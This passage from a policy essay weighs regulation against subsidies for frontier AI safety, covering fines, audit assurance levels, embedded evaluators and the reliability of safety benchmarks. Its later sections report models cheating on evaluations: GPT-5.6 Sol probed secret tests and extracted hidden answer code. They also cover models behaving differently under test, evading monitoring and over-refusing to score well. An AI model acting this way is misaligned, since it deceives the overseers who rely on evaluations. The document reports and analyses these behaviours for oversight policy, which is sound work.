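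But a company that lied to get a safety subsidy would also risk punishment, because lying to obtain public money is an offence in most legal systems. The state laws also excuse false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, which are common in a field with immature tests, but it makes a case against a company harder to win.

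A bigger weakness is that vague promises are hard to break. If a framework promises to "test each model thoroughly", the company can claim compliance after almost any testing. If it promises 500 attempts by outside experts to extract weapons advice, an auditor can count them. Because the state laws penalise companies for breaching their own frameworks, they give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A funder can refuse to pay until the company makes specific promises. A legislature could also write specific tests into law, but none of these three did. The California committee says its bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

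### Covering every developer

A law also covers companies that would stay out of a voluntary scheme, paid or unpaid. This is the strongest of the four premises, because even a better contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign it.

A law's coverage still depends on its definitions. The three state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The main duties, including Illinois's audit, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Today's frontier developers probably all meet both tests. But a new company with several billion dollars from investors and no sales could train an equally powerful model without needing a safety framework or audit. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a short notice with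 details such as the model's release date and intended uses. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell which developers a rule covers, because they can't normally see how much computation a company has used for training in total. California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions each year, whether people other than the developer could verify who meets them. Until they can, a regulator has to rely on a secretive developer's own account to know whether the rule covers it.

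The EU AI Act has a different gap. According to *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), it does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and its recitals exclude models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore have a dangerous model in its laboratory before the AI Office's powers clearly apply. The state laws cover some of this activity through the summaries of risks from internal use, but companies write those summaries themselves.

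These gaps weaken the premise but do little to support the case for payment. A subsidy could in principle fill a gap by going to a company below the revenue threshold or to work on an unreleased model, but only if the company applied.

### No way out

A company can drop a voluntary promise when it no longer suits the company, as Google did with its promise not to build AI for weapons, but it cannot drop a law that way. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and New York has the same requirement. To escape these duties, the developer would have to stop doing business with these models in the state. In the EU, even leaving the market would not necessarily end a case, because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or later if an investigation has restarted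 that period.

The state laws, though, give a company an easier way out of its commitments, because it may change its own framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If a framework promises outside testing before every release and the company decides that the testing takes too long, it can remove the promise, explain why, and still comply with the law. A three-year funding contract might hold the company to the original promise more firmly, since neither side could usually change the contract alone.

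Companies can also loosen the law itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators amended SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. An earlier analysis by the same committee explains that the audits had been delayed until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. New York's act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature made this cut before the act had taken effect.

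Lobbying of this kind is slow and public, and it changes the law for everyone, so it doesn't help a company that wants to keep an awkward file from an auditor next week. The premise therefore mostly holds, at least for access and reporting duties. It is much weaker for the safety promises themselves, which the company can still revise under the state laws.

In the EU, the Commission can make a developer's commitments legally binding and can reopen a case if the developer breaks them. This arrangement falls between a promise and a rule, because the developer keeps some say over what it promises but loses the right to withdraw. It doesn't rule out paying the developer.

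### When cheating stops paying

A company that considers cheating will compare what it would gain with what it might lose. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, such as the money saved by skipping promised tests and the extra sales from an earlier release. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects the cheating and the authorities act on it. If they do, the company must return any payment it received, *R*, and bears a further penalty, *F*. Its expected gain is then

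*g* − *p*(*R* + *F*),

and it gains nothing by cheating if *p*(*R* + *F*) ≥ *g*. This treats the company as caring only about money and as indifferent to risk. Damage to its reputation, or a ban on selling a model, would count as part of *F*.

Suppose a company can gain $30 million by cheating on a commitment that the government paid it $10 million to make. If the contract requires threefold repayment, a company caught cheating loses $30 million in all, so the contract deters cheating only if detection is certain. Now suppose a law imposes the same duty without payment. If the company's turnover is $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which deters the same cheating at a 5% chance of detection.

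| Penalty | Total loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment only | $10 million | Cannot deter |
| Threefold repayment | $30 million | 100% |
| State-law maximum, first violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| State-law maximum, later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| New York's original maximum, later violation | $30 million | 100% |
| EU maximum | $600 million | 5% |

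In this calculation, the EU figure is the best argument for binding rules, but the state figures are a strong reason not to treat all binding rules alike. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) confirms California's limit of $1 million per violation. In Illinois, at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, a company with $30 million to gain would need to expect penalties for 11 separate violations before the fines exceeded its gain. The paid contract with threefold repayment would deter this company better than any of the three state laws.

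Supporters of payment can also reply that a contract can set *F* as high as the parties agree. The formula is the same whether the penalty comes from a statute or a contract. A funding agreement that required repayment of the $10 million plus a $590 million penalty would deter cheating at the same 5% chance of detection.

But a company has to agree to this. Auditors make mistakes, so even an honest company risks a penalty. If the chance of a wrongful penalty is 2%, an honest company that signs the $600 million contract expects to lose $12 million, more than the $10 million it would receive, so it would do better not to sign. The government could raise the payment, lower the penalty or improve the audit, but it cannot simply choose the penalty that deters best. A legislature can set that penalty because companies in its jurisdiction cannot decline.

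Wrongful penalties also make deterrence itself harder, under a law as much as under a contract. If an honest company faces a chance *r* of a penalty, cheating raises its risk only from *r* to *p*, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *r*)(*R* + *F*) ≥ *g*.

With *r* at 2%, the $600 million penalty deters only if the chance of catching a cheat is at least 7%. If the authorities penalised honest companies as often as dishonest ones, no fine would deter anyone. That is a practical reason, in addition to fairness, for the safeguards in the Commission's regulation, which give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and let it see the documents they are based on.

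The 5% figure also assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, $60 million, the chance of a penalty would have to be 50%. An office that detected half of all violations would then have to fine every offender it caught. A regulator may hesitate to do that when the evidence is technical and the company can afford years of litigation. Companies aren't deterred by fines they don't expect a regulator to impose, which is the risk with laws such as New York City's on hiring algorithms, where enforcement has been weak. A funder can withhold a payment without first winning a lawsuit, but the attorney general of Illinois has to bring a civil action to recover even $1 million.

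## The view that access matters more than legal form

A fine deters a company only if somebody detects the breach, and detection depends on what the auditor can see. Some people therefore think the debate over payment versus regulation focuses on the wrong thing. They argue that an audit's reliability depends on the auditor's access, skill and independence, regardless of whether the auditor is there because of a law, a contract or the company's goodwill. EU and California law give this view some support, since both bind developers but only EU law lets officials examine a model.

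Financial auditing also supports this view. The law required Enron and Wirecard to have audited accounts, but both companies still collapsed in accounting scandals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses these cases to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The paper also gives consumer product testing as an example of voluntary checking that works. Companies pay independent laboratories to test their products because customers avoid those without a trusted certificate.

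The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much it relies on trusting the company. The grade does not depend on whether the audit is compulsory. Several of the 48 co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, so their case for more auditing deserves some caution. The scale is still useful to readers who doubt that case.

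This view is partly a response to what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what was examined. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and find it safe, while the company's own researchers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. Or the company might relax a filter a week after the test. These are failures of coverage, as defined earlier, within a single company, and they can occur even if every developer takes part in the scheme.

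### The four levels

An **AAL-1** audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor sends questions to several versions of the model, can read the reasoning they write before answering, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor takes these statements largely at face value. The audit can find a model that writes working attack code in standard tests, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents. It can miss dangers that only sophisticated testing would reveal, models the company did not mention, and intentional concealment.

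**AAL-2** takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of the main systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, and its full internal argument that a system is safe. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor still trusts that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A company could defeat the audit with a secret training run or a sustained effort to hide a problem.

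OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of its computing on safety shows the limits of AAL-2. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing, including 15 for safety. If it leaves a 25-unit training run out of its records, the auditor sees 15 safety units out of 75, or 20%. Every record the auditor checks could be accurate even though the company broke its promise.

AAL-3 would make that omission hard to hide. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and may examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. Cryptographic records account for the company's computing, so a large undisclosed training run should show up. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one member of the audit teams is honest and competent. A company could deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring, colluding with others, or using chips compromised before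 delivery.

Under **AAL-4**, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its sites at short notice, check the hardware, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing or theft. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. The remaining risks are methods of evasion that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

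The table gives their January 2026 estimates. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and the last two dates assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
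| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

### What neither a law nor a subsidy can buy yet

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level in practice at the time, and most outside evaluators had less access than that. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, because auditors lacked both the technology and the organisation to carry them out.

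Neither a legal requirement nor a billion-dollar government offer would therefore produce an AAL-4 audit. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for developers, since a $1 million audit costs a company with a turnover of $20 billion only 0.005% of a year's sales. Auditors lack a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing, and a way to examine valuable models without risking their theft. One system for protected testing has had trials with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research on such tools. Such funding would help inspectors working under a law as much as auditors working under a contract.

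Until the tools exist, both laws and paid schemes have to rely on audits that are much better at finding mistakes than lies. In a hypothetical example, an auditor catches 80% of honest mistakes and 10% of lies. If 18 of 20 false claims are mistakes and 2 are lies, the auditor catches about 73% of them. If 10 are mistakes and 10 are lies, the auditor catches 45%.

Legal form may affect an audit's reliability even when access is identical, because fines and payments can both tempt companies to lie. The way a government gets an auditor into a company can therefore change the mix of false claims the auditor encounters. A company that volunteers without pay has less reason to lie than one that stands to lose $600 million, although the volunteer may still want to protect its reputation.

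The legal powers described earlier also differ on this scale. Illinois's annual audits could reach AAL-2, but the act doesn't specify that depth. The European Commission can ask for access close to what AAL-3 requires, though without the years of continuous monitoring. California's transparency act requires no outside audit, so a company could comply without reaching even AAL-1.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

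If access matters most, a government needs a way to persuade companies to grant it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an in-kind subsidy. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from *tort* claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when customers misused their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty somebody's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster but would have little or no claim against the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would continue to apply.

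Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants governance to focus on companies rather than individual models. Governance could then cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security, which would reduce abstraction errors. The government could license several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Competition might produce better methods, but developers have an obvious reason to prefer an undemanding certifier. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

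The number of developers that join would depend on how much they expect to lose in court. If certification costs $10 million a year, a company that expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims has a strong reason to apply, while one that expects to pay $2 million has none. This could work well, because the companies with the most harmful products might be the most eager to join. But if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the protection is worth little and few companies will open their records to get it.

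Legal protection costs the treasury almost nothing, but some victims lose compensation because of it. A false clearance is therefore worse than in a cash scheme. A government can demand a grant back from a company that misled its auditor, but it is harder to help people whose lawsuits the courts have already dismissed. The company would also have had less financial reason to prevent misuse while its safeguards were weaker than the certificate implied.

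### What California enacted

California's Senate Bill 813 initially resembled Ball's idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, a group where Ball was a fellow in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, the bill gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. A later draft weakened this to the presumption of reasonable care. By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. In August, the trade group BSA welcomed amendments that removed the commission and the standards, but it still had significant concerns about the bill.

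The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 is much more modest. According to the final text on GovBuddy, a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise and independence, and create procedures to suspend those that misrepresent their findings or fall below appropriate standards. Designated auditors must report annually on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. But developers do not have to hire one, and the only legal benefit of doing so is that they may be able to use the audit as evidence in court.

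Even this benefit is uncertain. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to describe each deficiency they find and, where appropriate, how to fix it, and to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If a company ignored a warning and someone was later harmed, the victim's lawyers might try to obtain the report and use it against the company. A developer that suspects its own safeguards are weak could reasonably decide that not having an audit is safer.

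AB 1405 regulates auditors more firmly than SB 813 does. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first register with the state. Auditors may not check their own work, and a firm may not assign someone to audit a subject in which they had an important role at the same company during the previous 12 months. The legislature weakened one safeguard. Early versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards.

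Neither law gives auditors a right of access, so they have to negotiate it with the companies they audit. California has therefore legislated for skill and independence, but not for access, the third thing that is supposed to make an audit reliable. AB 1405 does usefully require the auditor's report to disclose material gaps in access, but the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

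### Compulsory membership in finance

Private examiners can inspect firms that are legally required to take part. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, supervises brokerage firms in the United States, and federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. A firm that refuses to hand over records risks suspension, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

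Like FINRA, Ball's certifiers would be private bodies under government supervision, but a developer could choose never to use them, or leave if their questions became awkward. Compulsory membership would prevent both and give examiners a lasting right of access, but it would not give them the skill to use it. A FINRA for AI created tomorrow would lack the same tools as other auditors, and its inspectors could do no more than an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit until someone developed those tools.

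Brundage and colleagues prefer another model from finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. An AI equivalent would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. This would help against lax auditing, but it would take a separate law or incentive to make a reluctant developer hire an auditor.

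### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, two developers offered more access though no law required it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress and, as a first step, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies later signed the White House accord.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company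 practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The company withholds details of its models' design because evaluators may also work for other AI companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

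Anthropic has created three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. The middle tier offers more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

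OpenAI's promise had produced less by mid-October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* mention the promise in their coverage of Anthropic's announcement, but neither names an evaluator working inside OpenAI.

METR's arrangement is good evidence that companies can grant access without being compelled. It goes further than EU law in that METR's staff have an office in the company, whereas the European Commission has to open an evaluation before it can ask for similar access. But it falls short of the Commission's power to demand source code, which would normally reveal a model's design. On the assurance scale, METR's access seems to go beyond AAL-2 in places but not to reach AAL-3, which requires full access to every model. A level also describes the work an auditor has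 done, so METR would have to use this access well before its findings deserved a higher level.

Six people may struggle to do that. In the *Global Security Mag* article "Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks", Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. Suzu Labs is a security company, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If a company produces 1,000 relevant documents a month and each takes an hour to read properly, six people working 150 hours each have 900 hours, so they couldn't read everything even if they ran no tests of their own.

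### Access that a company can take back

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, while no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Anthropic also decided which evaluators to admit, how much each would see and what would stay off limits. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

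The timing of a withdrawal of access matters more than its likelihood, because a company has most reason to restrict its auditors when it has something to hide. Suppose auditors with full access would catch 80% of a company's false claims. If the company keeps them away from the projects behind half of its false claims, they would catch only 40%, though their remaining access may still look impressive.

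Ending the arrangement altogether would be visible, and the public could draw its own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest formalising this by having auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence. But quiet restrictions are harder to notice. METR can contest redactions to what it has written, but that right doesn't help if it was never shown a document. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers be open about limits on access and allow private interviews with staff. Both measures would make quiet restrictions harder, but a developer would still have to agree to them.

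Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation and don't claim that voluntary access is enough. They want a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Private auditors would do the technical work, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and because relying on one institution would concentrate power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits. They could also make audits a condition of selling AI to the state.

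This reply accepts much of the objection. Access determines what an auditor can find on a given visit, but the right to return depends on a law or contract. A subsidy contract could secure that right, but only a law could require every competitor to admit auditors too.

Anthropic has asked for such a law. In June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing modeled on aviation safety. The company's accompanying proposal would require developers to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk report, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. That is less than METR now has at Anthropic, but the law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

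## Can safety be measured well enough to pay for or to require?

Even an evaluator with full access to a company has to decide what to measure. A government can pay for or require a level of spending on safety, a set of safety steps, or a level of safety in the finished model. Training a model from human feedback, which most chatbot developers do, is a good test case for all three measures because it makes a model both safer and more useful.

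In this kind of training, raters compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they picked. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the raters prefer a refusal, and the model learns to refuse. They also prefer the clearer answer when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, which makes the model a better product. The developer can use the same raters, software and computers for both.

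### Spending

Invoices and computer logs show fairly well how much a developer spent on human feedback, but not how much of that money went to safety. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a million comparisons, of which 100,000 concern dangerous requests. If only those comparisons count as safety work, the developer spent $10 million on safety, and a 25% tax credit would be worth $2.5 million. But the developer could argue that the whole $100 million qualifies, because the training teaches the model to follow instructions and a model that ignores instructions is dangerous. The credit would then be worth $25 million.

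Both figures are honest, because some comparisons serve both purposes, as when a rater prefers an answer that helps a chemistry student but leaves out a hazardous step. An auditor might avoid the problem by counting everything the company's safety department does as safety work, but the company could then move its human-feedback team into that department. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call a milder version of this "safety by association", where work passes as safety research because a safety team released it. They also warn that researchers have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Similar relabeling is familiar from research tax credits.

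A narrower definition helps. The government could pay only for comparisons about weapons, rated by outside specialists, since these have little commercial value and come with an invoice from another firm. But it would still reward spending rather than results, so a developer that learned to teach the same refusals with half as many comparisons would lose half its credit.

Spending does have some connection with safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks models to test their safeguards, and has found some recent models much harder to break than others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the difference mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences. But those resources went into building and testing particular defences, whereas in the example, reported safety spending could rise from $10 million to $100 million without any more comparisons about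 dangerous requests.

### Steps

Under a process measure, an auditor would check whether the developer collected 100,000 comparisons about dangerous requests, had two people rate each one, and let an outside team attack the model for 200 hours before release. The auditor can do this from records and interviews, without deciding what the whole training programme was for.

The easiest way for a developer to cheat is to carry out the required steps badly. It could use crude requests that its model already refuses, give raters three seconds for each comparison, or hire an inexperienced team to attack the model. A contract or law can add detail to prevent this, but too much detail ties developers to one method. According to AISI, defences against biological misuse improved after companies added other layers, such as real-time monitoring and rapid repair of newly found weaknesses. A developer that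 must complete 100,000 comparisons, regardless of its other defences, has less money and time for such improvements.

A developer can also carry out a safety step properly and still leave open whether its model is safe. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited written reasoning. The evaluation would have satisfied a rule that only required an outside evaluation, but METR did not consider any of its main numerical estimates robust. METR also cautioned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

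Some of a company's practices may be better evidence of safety than a test score. METR was reassured that OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model extensively, shared incidents with METR, and did not train the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. These practices affect whether anyone would notice a dangerous model. But METR warns that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitoring. An evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to establish that.

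### Test results

Outcome measures come closest to what the public wants to buy. Most are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A verifier with access to the right version of a model can score it on a benchmark, but may not know what the score represents.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They then compared the models' rankings on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models, arranged so that a higher score always means a safer model.

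| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have used to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
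| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench is the closest of these to the human-feedback example, and a developer could raise its score just by training a larger model. Researchers disagree about whether such tests measure alignment or general capability. Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, among their tests of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025) used the same website's ratings as its measure of general capability.

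Later work supports part of the 2024 finding and narrows it. *PropensityBench* found almost no relation (a correlation of about 0.10) between those ratings and safe conduct. AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Both results fit the lower half of the table, where scores on tests of conduct do not rise with capability. A payer could therefore choose tests of what a model does over tests of what it knows. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction, but they insist on measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability rather than trusting intuition.

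*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent check, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for its main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation with capability was negative. Tests that supposedly measured the same thing often disagreed. Some pairs of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests had correlations near or below zero, so two governments that each chose a respectable refusal test could pay different developers.

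Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by another AI model, predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as the subject did. They caution that disagreement does not prove the tests are bad, because safety may have several dimensions. A contract has to state which of these dimensions earn money, whereas a researcher can report them all.

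### When money depends on a score

*Goodhart's law* holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A high refusal score may be a sign of careful training when nobody is paid for it, but once the score is worth $50 million, developers look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may not be careful training.

The easiest way for a model to score well on refusal tests is to refuse too much. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that tests generally define safety as refusing harmful questions, though newer work also looks at how helpful the answer is. If raters always prefer a refusal when a question mentions nerve agents, the model will also refuse a history student's question about them. Desai and colleagues found that models that do better at refusing harmful requests tend to do worse on tests for excessive refusal.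 Payment should therefore depend on both refusing harmful requests and avoiding excessive refusal, much as ZEW's milestones would require a model to be useful as well as safe.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a benchmark on which a model could do well without any judgement at all. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether 571 records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies):

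F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Averaging the model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records instead yields 0.5, the score expected from tossing a coin.

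The formula also affects whether R-Judge tracks capability. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when accuracy was averaged over both kinds of record, but 0.16 when only accuracy on the safe records counted. Wang and colleagues had put that second correlation at 0.85 in their first nine models, before they expanded the sample to 20. They also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared among 18 (+0.02). A government that set a milestone using one model from each of the five or so frontier developers would have an even smaller sample than those seven models.

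A developer can also pass by repeating a test until chance produces a high enough score. Suppose the pass mark is 90, a model's true score is 88, and chance moves each result by about two points. One attempt has a 16% chance of passing, but ten independent attempts have an 82% chance of at least one pass. A payer can prevent this by making developers register a single attempt in advance, or by averaging the results of all attempts.

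Small changes in a model's instructions can also affect its test results. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. That range is useful to a buyer, but Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the tendency to cheat. A developer could add such an instruction for the test and leave it out of the product, so the payer would have to test the model exactly as customers receive it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result does not guarantee good conduct in use.

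Counting incidents instead of test failures creates a worse incentive, because a developer paid for reporting fewer incidents could earn the money by monitoring less. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to escape detection.

Tests in which skilled people attack a model's safeguards are harder to game than fixed questions, and ZEW's milestones would also use them. AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for the second. The time experts need is a good candidate for a milestone, because it measures the defence directly and lets the developer use any method that works, such as human feedback or monitoring. But it depends on the attackers' skill, and a developer would concentrate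 on whichever kinds of misuse the contract named. AISI also eventually broke the safeguards of every system it tested, so a payer would only be paying for attacks to take longer.

### One evaluation, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how much money could depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the answer.

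A time horizon measures capability, but a government might still use one in a safety contract. Suppose it pays a developer $20 million for keeping its released model's time horizon below a fixed limit. The theory is that a model that cannot manage long projects alone can do less damage without supervision. The table applies two possible limits to METR's results.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | 24-hour limit | 100-hour limit |
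|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Paid | Paid |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Not paid | Paid |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Not paid | Not paid |

Each method is defensible but has a serious flaw. Counting cheating as failure respects the rules of the task, but may understate the abilities of a model clever enough to break them. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The uncertainty interval for METR's usual method is also wide, extending from well below the 24-hour limit to well above it.

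Under this contract, the usual method would also reward cheating. METR counts every attempt it marks as cheating as a failure, which lowers the time horizon, so a model that cheated more could help its developer stay under the limit. A contract that paid for a high score would instead reward undetected cheating, which would raise the score.

The scoring choice also changes how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be far above the 16 hours or more that METR had reported for Mythos Preview. The test also has few long tasks, with only five of 228 meant to take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder.

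METR still judged from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. An expert judgement like this can inform a release decision, but it is awkward as a condition for payment because a developer that loses $20 million will dispute it.

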